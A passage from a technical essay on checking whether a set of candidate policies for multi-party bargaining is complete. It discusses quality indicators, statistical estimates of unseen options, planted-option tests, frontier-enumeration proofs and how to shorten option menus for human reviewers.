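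Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that people often place the reference point at the nadir or slightly beyond it. If it is exactly at the nadir, (10, 10), the policies at the two ends of the frontier, a and e, add nothing to the hypervolume, so a builder could lose both without changing the score. In bargaining, the disagreement point is a better choice, because the hypervolume then measures only outcomes that leave every party at least as well off as having no deal.

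The other indicators depend on units. If the second party's utilities were scaled to 40 per cent of their present size, ε would be 18 without e and 20 without a, which reverses the order of those two losses. The same change would multiply every hypervolume by 0.4 without changing their order, provided the builder also rescaled the reference point. Karl and colleagues recommend scaling every objective to run from 0 to 1. When the true limits are unknown, they suggest estimating them from the options evaluated so far, but this makes the scale depend on the search. If the search missed e, the second party's best utility would appear to be 80 instead of 125, and each of that party's shortfalls would count for 56 per cent more than it should.

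### When nobody knows the true frontier

The hypervolume can rank two sets when the true frontier is unknown, but it doesn't show how much is missing. The set {a, b, d, e} has a hypervolume of 6,300. The only easy upper limit is the rectangle up to the ideal point, with an area of 12,500. The set fills 50 per cent of that rectangle, which makes its coverage look poor even though the complete frontier fills only 52 per cent.

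For the distance-based indicators, researchers usually pool the options from every method they have run, remove the dominated ones and use the rest as R. Röpke and colleagues did this when they compared IPRO with weighted sums. Suppose a weighted-sum search finds a, b and e, and an evolutionary search finds b, d and e. The pooled frontier is {a, b, d, e}. The first search has an ε of 25 against this frontier because it missed d, and the second has an ε of 20 because it missed a. This compares the two searches fairly on the options they found between them.

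But the pooled set itself has an ε of 0, although its true error is 12. Neither search found c, so ε misses the gap around it. This is a serious problem for a builder who follows the earlier advice to pool all search results, because the candidate set is then the same as the reference frontier, apart from dominated options. IGD, IGD+ and ε are therefore all zero, however much the searches missed.

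The density of the pool also affects IGD and IGD+. If one method contributes fifty near-copies of b, the average mostly measures distance to the part of the frontier around b. The ε-indicator takes a maximum, so near-copies hardly affect it.

Some indicators compare two or more sets directly, without using the frontier. Tanabe and Li point out that these measure only the sets' relative quality, so they don't reveal a gap that all the sets share. Evidence about such a gap must come from another source, such as a statistical estimate of unseen options or a proof like the one Li and colleagues provide for problems written in logic.

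Pooling does work well for measuring later losses. The full list of candidates is the right reference for checking what the verifier removed or what a shortened menu leaves out, because it still includes any option that was dropped later.

### Indicators for one region of the frontier

Parties often care about only part of the frontier. Tanabe and Li review 14 indicators that score a set on a *region of interest*. A user states an aspiration point, meaning the utilities they would like to get, and the indicator measures how well the set covers the frontier around it. (Researchers call this a reference point too, but it has a different purpose from the one used for the hypervolume.)

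Tanabe and Li found three definitions of the region in earlier studies, which can produce very different regions. In the running example, suppose the aspiration point is the ideal point, (100, 125). Policy c is nearest by straight-line distance, at 66.7, just ahead of d at 67.3. Policy d is nearest by largest shortfall, as it is under the equally weighted Tchebycheff score. A region centred on the closest policy could therefore be centred on c or d. Tanabe and Li also found that the ranking of the six algorithms they tested depended on which indicator they used.

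With several parties, whoever sets the aspiration point influences which options look worth having. The bargaining rule provides a less arbitrary region to measure. Under the Nash rule, the builder can set the hypervolume's reference point at (35.2, 44), the earlier thresholds for beating b when c is missing. Losing a or e then leaves the hypervolume unchanged, while losing b reduces it by 143, losing d by 192, and losing c by 204. The largest reduction now comes from losing c, the option whose loss changes the result, but the margin over d is small and the order could differ in another example. This version also ignores the ends of the frontier, which matter under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

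### Indicators for several parties

So far each party has had a single utility, but a party may have several objectives. In drone route planning, for instance, a regulator cares about safety and compliance, and an operator cares about cost and flexibility. Each party then has its own frontier, and researchers usually calculate an indicator for each party and average the results.

Averaging scores across parties can hide a large imbalance between them. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, compare two sets of options for two parties. The first set has an IGD of 0.73 for each party, and the second has 0.14 for one party and 1.36 for the other. The averages are 0.73 and 0.75, so the sets look almost equally good.

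Their alternative is based on the Nash product:

*Ψ(A) = product over parties m of (C − Lₘ(A) − λₘ × Vₘ(A)).*

Lₘ is party m's loss, such as its IGD, and C is a constant that keeps every factor positive. With C = 2 and without the V term, the balanced set scores 1.27 × 1.27 = 1.61 and the lopsided one 1.86 × 0.64 = 1.19.

Vₘ is a penalty for options that require party m to concede too much. An option's *concession rate* for a party is its distance from the nearest option that is optimal for that party, divided by the largest such distance among the options that are optimal for the other parties. In the running example, measured in utilities, c requires the first party to give up 33 of the 90 units between a and e, a rate of 0.37, and the second party to give up 58 of 115, a rate of 0.50. Each party has a threshold between 0 and 1. Vₘ adds up the amounts by which the options' concession rates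 for party m exceed its threshold, and λₘ is the weight on this sum.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, if λ is large enough, the score satisfies four axioms:

- It rises when one party's score improves and nobody else's gets worse.
- It treats the parties alike.
- It is higher for a more equal division of the same total.
- It falls when an option outside the jointly acceptable region replaces one inside it.

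The tests of the score covered 23 existing problems and 12 new ones in which no option is optimal for every party. The problems had two or three parties with two to five objectives each, and each algorithm ran 30 times. Average IGD and the Nash-based score ranked different algorithms first on 16 of the 22 existing problems without a tie. In twelve of the existing problems, the goal is to find a point on a map that is close to each party's own targets. An algorithm that merges everyone's objectives into one list came first on all twelve by average IGD but had the worst average rank by the Nash-based score.

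That reversal happened because many of the merged algorithm's options required a concession from at least one party, and the researchers had set the thresholds to zero for the map problems. Imbalance alone doesn't explain it. In a representative run on one of these problems, the merged algorithm had IGDs of 5.7 and 5.4 for the two parties, while an algorithm designed for several parties had 15.9 and 15.8. The merged algorithm was much closer to both parties' frontiers and almost as balanced, so without the penalty it would have had the higher Nash-based score.

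Penalising lopsided options makes sense if any option in the set might be chosen. But extra lopsided options do no harm under the Nash rule, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs them, so the penalised score can be a misleading measure of a candidate set's completeness.

The choice of the constant C can change which set ranks higher, although Zhao and colleagues write that it doesn't affect comparisons between sets. In their second illustration, a set near the parties' common optimum has IGDs of 5.18 and 1.78, and a set that favours one party has 5.42 and 0.40. Without the penalty, the first set ranks higher when C is 6, with a score of 3.46 against 3.25, but the second ranks higher when C is 10, with 44.0 against 39.6. C works like a disagreement point, since it is the loss at which a party's utility reaches zero. In the experiments, Zhao and colleagues set it just above the largest loss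 in ten trial runs of a standard algorithm, so it depends partly on how badly those runs went.

A test that used no search algorithm gives stronger support for multiplying. The researchers made two fixed sets of 100 options, one close to the first party's optimal options and one halfway between the two parties'. The Nash-based score, now calculated from hypervolumes, was higher for the halfway set with 2 to 20 objectives per party, while the two sets' average hypervolumes were almost the same. The ranking also held when the researchers moved the reference point from 5 to 100 per cent of the objectives' range beyond the nadir, although the scores changed a lot.

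For problems with no known frontier, Zhao and colleagues divide each party's hypervolume by the highest that any compared method achieved for that party, then multiply the results. On five of six drone-routing problems, the same algorithm scored best on this measure and on the sum of hypervolumes. The measure has the same flaw as a pooled frontier, because a method can get the highest possible score for a party even when every method missed what that party wanted most.

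These indicators are most useful when each party has several objectives. If each party has only one utility, its own frontier is its best option. A set containing only a and e then has no loss for either party, so without the penalty it gets a perfect score even though it contains no compromise.

### A protocol for reporting coverage

A builder can report coverage in five steps:

1. **Put the parties on a common scale.** Subtract the disagreement point from every outcome vector, remove options that leave a party with a negative gain, and divide each party's gains by its best available gain. Use the same divisors for every set, and report which search found each party's best option.
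2. **Report several indicators.** Use ε for the largest gap, with the option and party it affects, and add the hypervolume and IGD+. If parties have several objectives, report each party's score before any average or product.
3. **Vary the reference point.** Calculate the hypervolume from the disagreement point, from a slightly lower point and from the thresholds for the chosen bargaining rule. If the order of two sets changes, report that the comparison is undecided.
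4. **Describe the reference frontier.** List the methods that contributed to it and what each one found. Do not present a pooled set's zero error against itself as evidence of coverage.
5. **Report the change in the chosen outcome.** Apply each bargaining rule to the set and to the reference frontier, with the same disagreement and ideal points, and show what each party gains or loses from the difference.

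If the verifier removed c from the running example, the report would give an ε of 0.096, which is 12 divided by the second party's best gain of 125. The hypervolume would fall from 0.520 to 0.504. The report would also list how the selected option changes, from c to b under the Nash rule and from c to d under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with each party's gain or loss.

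## Estimating what has not been proposed

Several checks provide evidence about options that every search missed, while quality indicators can't reveal them. Repeated sampling gives the weakest evidence because it only shows what one proposer tends to generate. A proof can show that no frontier option is missing, but few problems allow such a proof.

### Repeating the search

Suppose a proposer generates a certain policy with probability p each time the builder asks, regardless of its earlier answers. It misses the policy on one request with probability 1 − p, and on n requests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the policy appears at least once is therefore

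*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

This chance first reaches 95 per cent at 299 requests if p is 0.01, and at 2,995 requests if p is 0.001. If p is zero, the chance stays at zero however many requests are made.

The builder doesn't know p for a policy that nobody has thought of, but can still use the formula to find a likely upper limit for it. After 299 requests, any policy that the proposer generates at least 1 per cent of the time has had at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing. If a policy is still absent, the proposer probably generates it less than 1 per cent of the time.

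With a search algorithm, the builder can apply the same reasoning to whole runs. *Multi-objective analysis of computational models* (Doncieux, Liénard and colleagues, 2015) describes the attainment function, which is the probability that a run finds an option at least as good as a chosen outcome on every objective. The builder estimates it from the share of independent runs that succeed. If 5 of 20 runs find something at least as good as c for both parties, the estimate is 25 per cent, and four runs would all miss c about a third of the time. If none of the 20 runs reaches some outcome, each run could still have a chance of up to 14 per cent of reaching it, at 95 per cent confidence.

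### What rare proposals reveal

The builder can learn more by sorting the proposals into *kinds*, each containing proposals that amount to the same policy. Suppose 200 independent requests produce 30 kinds, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice.

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds that appeared only once divided by the number of proposals. Here it is 12/200, so the next proposal has about a 6 per cent chance of being a new kind. To see why, suppose we take one of the 200 proposals at random and compare it with the other 199. Its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appeared only once, which is true of 12 of the 200. The next proposal is in almost the same position relative to all 200.

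The *Chao estimate*, after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns how many kinds are still unseen. If f₁ kinds appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, it is

*f₁² / (2f₂) = 144/12 = 12.*

Suppose every rare kind appears λ times on average in 200 requests. The standard formula for rare events then predicts that the number of kinds appearing once is λ times the number that never appear, and the number appearing twice is λ/2 times the number appearing once. Here, 12 kinds appeared once and 6 appeared twice, so λ = 1 and about 12 kinds never appeared. If some kinds are rarer than others, the rarest are the most likely to be missing, and the true number is higher. The estimate is therefore a minimum, apart from chance variation. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies this estimate to music collections, says "we could still be missing more".

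*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The Chao estimate from these counts is that he knew at least 23,800 words he never used. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses the same method to judge whether to continue cataloguing medieval chants. For one large group of chants, the catalogue listed 25,805 different items and the estimate was that at least 20,661 were missing, which would make the catalogue at most 56 per cent complete.

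*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) distinguishes the probability of seeing something new from the number of new things. If the 12 missing kinds shared the 6 per cent equally, each would have a 0.5 per cent chance per request, and the builder would need 598 more requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a particular missing kind.

Confusing the two quantities can make a list look nearly complete. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simple way to turn the Good–Turing figure into a count, which is to divide the number of kinds seen by the probability they cover. Here that is 30/0.94, or about 32. This gives only two missing kinds instead of 12, because the method assumes that unseen kinds are as common on average as those already seen. That is a bad assumption for language models, since a single idea can make up most of the output,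 as the river metaphor did. The paper proposes a hybrid estimator to deal with limitations like this one.

These estimates also require independent proposals. A model avoids repeating itself within a list, which increases the number of kinds that appear only once. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor experiment, 26 of the 37 images appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Lists are therefore a good way to find options, but the builder should count the lists that contain each kind rather than the proposals of that kind. The Chao estimate then uses the number of kinds that appear in exactly one list and the number that appear in exactly two.

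These counts don't measure how good the missing kinds are. If the bargaining rule scores each option separately, as the Nash rule does with a fixed disagreement point, the builder can limit the estimated chance that more proposals would include a better one. Each of 201 independent proposals is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the 201st beats the best of the first 200 is at most 1 in 201. But by the same argument, the chance that another 200 proposals would include a better one could be as high as 50 per cent.

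### Comparing two proposers

Suppose proposer A finds 30 options and proposer B finds 24, including 18 of A's. B has found 60 per cent of A's options. If B is just as good at finding the options A missed, its 24 options are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 40. Together they found 36 different options, so 4 remain unseen.

Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture*, because they estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch later. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, show that the simple formula is usually a little too low. If a options are only on A's list, b are only on B's and m are on both, the simple estimate of the number missing is ab/m. Their improved estimate is

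*(a + 1)(b + 1)/m = 13 × 7/18 ≈ 5.1,*

with a standard deviation of 3.6. The builder should therefore report about 5 missing options and make clear that the true number could easily be 2 or 9. This formula is for proposers that look for everything they can find. If the builder told each proposer to stop at a set number of options, the denominator is m − 2 and the estimate rises to 5.7.

The method works best when the lists overlap a lot. In one literature review that Webster and Kemp discuss, one person found 177 relevant papers and another found 265, with 171 on both lists. Together they found 271 papers, and the method gave an estimate of about 4 more that both had missed. For two medical lists of 323 and 101 people with only 3 names in common, the estimated total was 11,014 with a standard deviation of 7,638, which is too uncertain to be useful.

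The formula assumes that every option is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are 20 easy options and 40 hard ones. Each proposer, working separately, finds an easy option 90 per cent of the time and a hard one 15 per cent of the time. On average, each finds 24 options, and 17.1 are on both lists. The formula estimates that 2.8 options are missing, but the true number is 29. The proposers agree on most of what they find because the same options are easy for both. Any options that neither could find would not affect the counts.

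Two language models are therefore a poor pair of proposers. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different families sometimes share ideas and even long stretches of identical wording. Schaeffer and colleagues, who dispute how much models converge, did not test whether the models produce the same rare ideas, which is what matters most here. A better pair would be a language model and a group of people who haven't seen its list.

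The estimate can also be too high. If A looks for policies that suit farmers and B looks for policies that suit the city, their lists will overlap very little even if they have found almost everything. Both proposers need the same instructions for this check, even if the builder generates the options with separate prompts for each group.

### Estimates for language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could state but hasn't yet stated. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one model can convey a concept to another, which requires good prompts and an estimate of how much better a prompt could get.

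The researchers break prompts into short instructions, such as "no filler words", and treat each distinct instruction as a kind. The instructions can come from the web, a language model's suggestions or edits made by GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser. They search for the best combination and use the Chao estimate to gauge how many instructions they haven't found. Their prompts beat GEPA's on four of six benchmarks and did about as well on the other two.

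The estimated number of instructions was much less reliable. For HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it was 337 when a small model generated the instructions and 1,061 when a frontier model did. Leaving out one sampling run at a time changed the 337 to anywhere from 159 to 498. The estimate also depended heavily on how similar instructions had to be to count as the same kind. When the researchers merged only instructions with very similar wording, nearly every instruction counted as new and the supply seemed endless. When they merged more loosely, the same data gave totals from about 191 to 550, depending on the benchmark.

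A builder also has to decide when two policies count as different. The list will always look incomplete if any change in wording makes a new policy, and it will soon look finished if every policy with a dam counts as the same one. The builder should decide before sampling how much policies must differ in outcomes or actions to count as different kinds.

On four of five benchmarks, instructions that appeared once improved the prompt more on average than those that appeared at least three times. On HotpotQA, the average gain was 0.027 for the first group and 0.004 for the second. If rare policies are also more useful, the parties could be losing a lot even when the Good–Turing probability is low. Spangher and colleagues' estimate of the best possible prompt doesn't measure this loss either, because on five of the six benchmarks it equals the best score already observed, which assigns no value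 to the unseen instructions. They also note that their estimates concern what their own sampling process has yet to draw, "not what no sampling process could ever find".

The paper's main text contains an error that a builder could easily copy. It gives f₁²/(2f₂) as the total number of kinds, but Chao's formula uses that expression for the unseen kinds only. The total also includes the S kinds already found. In the example above, the printed formula would give a total of 12 when the builder has already seen 30. A footnote and the appendix use a correct version, which the researchers applied to their data:

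*S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).*

This formula gives 39.4 for the example, compared with 42 from the simpler one. It also works when no kind appears exactly twice, a case where the simpler formula would divide by zero.

### Hiding good options

The test suggested earlier for human reviewers also works on a proposer. The builder takes options that experts already know to be good, called *planted options*, and keeps them out of the prompts and the search's starting points. The builder then runs the proposer as usual and counts how many it rediscovers. Suppose it finds 15 of 20, a rate of 75 per cent. With so few planted options, the true rate could be from about 50 to 90 per cent. Even if the proposer found all 20, the builder could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was above 86 per cent.

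If the proposer found 45 other good options at the same rate of 75 per cent, there would be 60 such options, 15 of them missing. This is capture–recapture with the experts as the other proposer. It has the same weakness, because options that experts know about are probably easier to find than options nobody has thought of.

The discovery rate for each type of option can matter more than the overall rate. Suppose the proposer finds nine of ten planted one-sided options but only six of ten planted compromises. The builder then knows to search harder for compromises. A planted option can also expose a flaw in the search method. If the builder plants c, a weighted-sum search will miss it on every run. Repeating the search without planting c would never reveal this flaw.

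Spangher and colleagues use planted items to check their measurements. They gave models labelled examples and had them work out simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.51, and models with 14 billion or more scored about 0.80. The smallest model scored so close to chance that its failure on a concept is almost no evidence about whether the concept can be conveyed. Similarly, if a proposer misses most planted options, its failure to find anything new is no evidence that the list is complete.

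The test is fair only if the proposer has no other way of knowing the answers. A language model may have read about a well-known compromise during training, so the planted options should come from private work or postdate the model's training data. The builder also needs to decide in advance what counts as rediscovery, for example an option that gives every party at least the utility it would get from the planted option, minus ε.

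### Trying to beat the winner

Most omissions don't affect the result, so the builder can save effort by searching for one that would. The builder can look for a policy that a particular party or group would prefer to the current winner.

Some solvers already do something similar. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a constraint called a *Pareto-dominance cut*. Once the solver has found an option, the cut excludes every option that is no better for any party, so the next option the solver finds must be better for at least one.

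For bargaining, the builder should search for options that do more than improve one party's outcome. Suppose the set is {a, b, d, e} and the Nash rule has chosen b, with outcome (80, 55). A search for anything that gives the second party more than 55 will return e, which is already in the set and is terrible for the first party. The search should also require a product of gains above b's 4,400. Neither d nor e meets that condition, but the missing option c does, so the search has found a real omission.

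The builder can run such a search for each party and then for groups. For a group, the builder looks for a policy that is better than the winner for every member and leaves everyone else with, say, at least 90 per cent of their current gain. Ten parties can form 1,022 groups, counting single parties but not all ten together, so the builder may want to start with the parties that get the smallest share of their best gain.

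Like the gap searches, these searches should use a different method or model from the original search. They also need their own planted test. The builder can remove a known winner and its near-copies, then check whether the search finds that winner again when trying to beat the runner-up. If it doesn't, the search's failure to beat the real winner is little evidence that a better option doesn't exist.

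A search that strongly optimizes for a high score may also exploit mistakes in the simulator or in the predicted utilities. Anything it finds still has to pass the verifier, and the parties should confirm that they value it as much as the model predicted.

### Proving that nothing is missing

*Computing the Complete Pareto Front* (Ehlers, 2015) gives an algorithm that finds every outcome on the frontier when each party's outcome can take only a finite number of values. The algorithm requires an *oracle*, a procedure that, given an outcome for each party, always correctly determines whether some feasible policy does at least as well for all of them.

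Ehlers works with costs, so lower numbers are better. Suppose three parties each bear a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 3, which allows 64 combinations. The frontier consists of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1), but the builder doesn't know this. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It asks whether any policy keeps the costs within (3, 3, 3). The answer is yes.
2. It lowers each party's limit in turn by binary search, which halves the remaining range with each question. Six questions lead to (1, 2, 2).
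3. Any other frontier outcome must give at least one party a lower cost than (1, 2, 2) does. That leaves three regions to search, with limits (0, 3, 3), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1).
4. It asks about (3, 1, 3). The answer is yes, and five more questions lead to (2, 1, 1).
5. Any further frontier outcome must also be better than (2, 1, 1) for someone. That leaves five regions, with limits (0, 3, 3), (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1), (3, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 0). The answer is no for all five, so nothing is missing.

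This takes 18 questions, or 15 if the algorithm remembers earlier answers, because three of the questions are repeats. Ehlers proves that the number of questions is at most

*p(k⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1) + ψ(p),*

where p is the number of frontier outcomes, k is the number of parties, n is the number of values per party, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here the limit is 2 × (3 × 2 + 1) + 5 = 19.

The last term, ψ(p), is the number of questions needed to show that nothing is missing. It equals the number of final regions where the answer is no, which is five here. Ehlers proves that no algorithm can avoid these questions. For example, if we raise either of the first two limits in (1, 1, 3) by one, a known policy fits, so the answer to any question about looser limits would be yes. The only way to rule out a policy within (1, 1, 3) is to ask about (1, 1, 3) itself.

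For the running example, with 128 possible utility levels per party, the limit is 5 × (2 × 7 + 1) + 6 = 81 questions for 16,384 combinations. Showing that the list is complete takes only six of those questions. With two parties, ψ(p) is never more than p + 1, but it can grow much faster with more parties. Ehlers recommends the algorithm for problems with few frontier outcomes compared with the number of values. A builder can also stop the algorithm early and report the unchecked regions.

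The proof is valid only if the oracle's negative answers are correct. Training a neural network can't guarantee this, which is why IPRO can wrongly close a region. A satisfiability solver can, if the builder can write the whole problem as logical formulas. This is realistic when policies consist of a limited number of yes-or-no decisions, such as which sites to build on, and each party's utility is a simple sum of points for those decisions. The formulas must include the safety specification, or the frontier may consist of policies that the verifier would reject.

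The solver may have bugs, so Jabs and colleagues make it produce a proof that a separate program can check. Each time the solver finds an option, it adds a Pareto-dominance cut, a constraint that excludes every option that is no better on any objective. It continues until no option can satisfy all the constraints. They prove that if the checker accepts the proof of this contradiction, the options found include one for every outcome on the frontier. Recording the proof increased the average running time by 14 to 29 per cent, depending on the algorithm.

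Parties who have agreed on the Nash rule need only a proof that no feasible policy has a larger product of gains than the winner (see the first section). Either proof covers only the decisions someone included in the formulas. If nobody included a decision about repairing leaks, the proof does not cover policies that repair them.

### What each check allows a builder to claim

The table uses the results from the examples above.

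| Check | Claim it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 299 requests without a certain policy | The proposer probably generates it less than 1 per cent of the time | Independent requests |
| Good–Turing estimate of 6 per cent | About 6 in 100 further proposals would be new at first | Independent requests and a fixed definition of a kind |
| Chao estimate of 12 | This proposer could generate at least 12 or so more kinds | The same, and enough rare kinds to count |
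| Two proposers with 18 shared options | About 5 more options exist, and probably more if some are hard to find | Separate work on the same instructions |
| 15 of 20 planted options found | The proposer finds roughly 50 to 90 per cent of options like these | No leaks, and planted options that resemble the missing ones |
| Failed search for a better option | This method, with this budget, found nothing that beats the winner for the parties tested | Success on planted options |
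| Complete enumeration with an oracle | No frontier outcome is missing from the modelled problem | Correct negative answers, and values fine enough to matter |
| Enumeration with a checked proof | The same, without having to trust the solver | A correct checker and correct formulas |

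## Reducing the set to a number people can judge

A thorough search can produce far more policies than anyone can read. *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang, 2020) notes that one run of an evolutionary algorithm produces hundreds of non-dominated options, and cites a problem with four objectives for which an algorithm found 220,298. At 20 minutes each, even 300 policies would take 100 hours to read.

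A bargaining rule doesn't have this problem, because a computer can calculate 220,298 products of gains in a fraction of a second. So the builder can run the rule on the whole verified set and shorten the list only for the people who must approve the result.

### Do long menus make people choose badly?

The best-known evidence that large sets of options can discourage people from choosing comes from a Californian supermarket, where the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. The larger display attracted 60 per cent of passers-by and the smaller one 40 per cent, according to the review *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*. Of the people who stopped, 3 per cent bought a jam at the larger display and 30 per cent at the smaller one. This means that about 2 of every 100 passers-by bought a jam when the larger display was out, compared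 with 12 when the smaller one was.

In another of their experiments, published with the first in 2000, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those offered 30 were less satisfied with their choice (5.5 against 6.3 out of 7). Only 12 per cent of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48 per cent of those offered 6.

Later experiments often failed to find this effect, which researchers call *choice overload*. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean the larger menu did harm. A repeat of the jam study with 504 customers in a German supermarket found no harm either.

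Menu size can matter even though its average effect is near zero. The results varied more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the variance Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated, about 95 per cent of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70, so large menus do substantial harm in some settings and good in others. People with expertise or clear prior preferences tended to benefit from more options.

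*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 participants and identified four conditions that make overload more likely. It found a significant overall effect of menu size after accounting for these conditions. The table applies them to several parties choosing a policy.

| Condition | Does it hold in multi-party policy choice? |
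|---|---|
| Complex set of options | Yes. Policies differ in many respects, and no option on a frontier dominates another |
| Difficult task | Usually. The documents are technical and there is often a deadline |
| Uncertain preferences | Partly. Parties may know what they want in general but not what they think of a particular plan |
| Wish to save effort | It depends. A negotiator may study every page, and a minister with ten other decisions won't |

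The first condition is hard to avoid. Scheibehenne and colleagues reason that overload can occur only if no option is obviously best and many are non-dominated. Every option on a computed frontier is non-dominated.

Two larger studies since then have had mixed results, though neither repeats the original experiments. In *Let Me Think About It*, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025) had more than 2,248 people give real money to UK charities. A longer list of charities improved both the donations and the donors' experience. Natan (2025) studied a food delivery platform and found that a larger assortment attracted new customers but reduced how often people ordered.

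The most worrying result for bargaining is that adding options can make people more likely to keep a default. In *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022), participants could keep a default number of points or switch to another option, whose value they had to work out by arithmetic. When the only alternative was a good option, 9 or 10 per cent kept the default. In five menus that added an option few people had wanted on its own, 13 to 20 per cent kept it. The default in a negotiation is no deal, so a long menu might lead the parties to reject policies that would be better for all of them.

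### How many options to show

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction or purchases, which are weak evidence of how well people judge. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) measured accuracy and reports that people picked the best design less often from 8 or 16 options than from 2. Chance explains part of that drop, since a random guess is right half the time with 2 options and one time in 16 with 16.

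The evidence against showing only the winner is stronger. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises were more satisfied with their decision, and more likely to do an exercise, than people offered only one. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) studied how much people trust an extreme result from an AI's data analysis when they can also see other analyses of the same question. People who saw nine analyses relied less on the extreme result than those who saw three, but they found the task more demanding, and the additional analyses helped less than the first few. No experiment here settles the right number of options for a policy menu. Between four and nine full descriptions seems defensible, and the builder can test a draft menu on people who won't take part in the decision.

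### What belongs on the menu

People who review a winner need to see what they would give up by accepting it. A useful menu therefore contains:

- the winner under the agreed rule
- for each party, the highest-scoring option that gives that party at least 10 per cent more than the winner does
- each party's best option
- the disagreement point.

In the running example, the winner is c. The first party's nearest improvement is b and its best option is a, while the second party's are d and e. This menu contains all the policies in the set, so the set doesn't need shortening. With 300 policies and two parties, the same method still produces a menu of five. The 10 per cent margin is arbitrary, but without some margin the nearest improvement would often be a near-copy of the winner.

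Ten parties could need 21 options, though the number may be smaller because one policy can be the nearest improvement for several parties. The builder can save space by listing each party's best option as a row of utilities instead of a full description. Ishibuchi and colleagues likewise suggest presenting the best option for each objective to show the range. They don't expect anyone to choose these options, because they usually do very badly on another objective.

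### Picking a representative subset

The parties may also want a menu that represents the whole frontier, especially if they haven't settled on a rule. One way to shorten the menu is to drop a whole class of policies. Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2026), in *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity*, argue for keeping only the deterministic policies that remain on the frontier when lotteries are allowed, since these are easier to explain to a decision-maker. In the example, this keeps the supported options a, b and e and removes c, even if the parties refuse lotteries.

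Other methods start from the outcome vectors. To compare them, suppose the builder may keep only three of the five policies.

**Clustering** puts policies with similar outcomes into groups and keeps one from each group, usually the most central. The groups here are {a}, {b, c, d} and {e}, so the menu is a, c and e. Copies can distort this method. If the list contains two more versions of b, the centre of the middle group moves to b, and b replaces c on the menu.

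***k*-centre** keeps the *k* options that minimise the largest distance from any omitted option to the nearest kept one. If distance means the largest shortfall for any party, this is the same as minimising the additive ε-indicator. The best three are again a, c and e, with an error of 13.

**Hypervolume subset selection** keeps the options that together dominate the largest region. With the reference point at (0, 0), the best three are b, d and e, which together dominate an area of 6,100. This menu omits the Nash choice and the first party's best option.

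Checking every subset is rarely practical, since there are about 20 billion ways to choose 5 options from 300. Builders often use a greedy method, which starts with the option that has the largest hypervolume and repeatedly adds the one that increases the total most. *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020) gives a guarantee that the result has at least 63 per cent of the largest possible hypervolume. In the example, the greedy method chooses c, then b, then d, for an area of 5,854, or 96 per cent of the maximum. The method also has an advantage for bargaining when the reference point is the disagreement point. A single option's hypervolume is then its product of gains, so the first pick is always a Nash choice.

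The reference point remains a weakness because it affects which options are selected. When Ishibuchi and colleagues chose 9 options from 500, all 9 lay near the centre of the frontier with the reference point at the nadir, and more lay near the edges as they moved it away. In the example, moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (10, 10) changes the best three options from b, d and e to b, c and d. Ishibuchi and colleagues add that a decision-maker will want a convincing reason for the selection, which having the largest hypervolume does not provide.

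They propose minimising the *expected loss* instead. Suppose a person would have chosen option s from the full set. If s is missing, that person takes the substitute with the smallest shortfall, which is the loss. The expected loss is the average over every s in the full set, and is the same as the IGD+ indicator. Minimising it selects a, c and e, with an average loss of 5.2. The reason for this selection is easy to explain, but the method assumes that people are equally likely to want any option on the list, so near-copies distort the result.

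### The smallest-regret subset

Database researchers have studied a similar problem, which is how to show a user a few items from a long list without knowing what the user values. *RRR* (2018) describes regret as what a user loses by considering only the subset. For a particular way of scoring the options,

*regret ratio = (best score in the full set − best score on the menu) / best score in the full set.*

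*Maximum regret* is the largest regret ratio across a stated family of scoring methods, usually all weighted sums. The builder can fix the menu's size and minimise maximum regret. Alternatively, as in *GRMR* (2020), the builder can set the most regret that people will accept, such as 5 per cent, and look for the smallest menu that stays within that limit.

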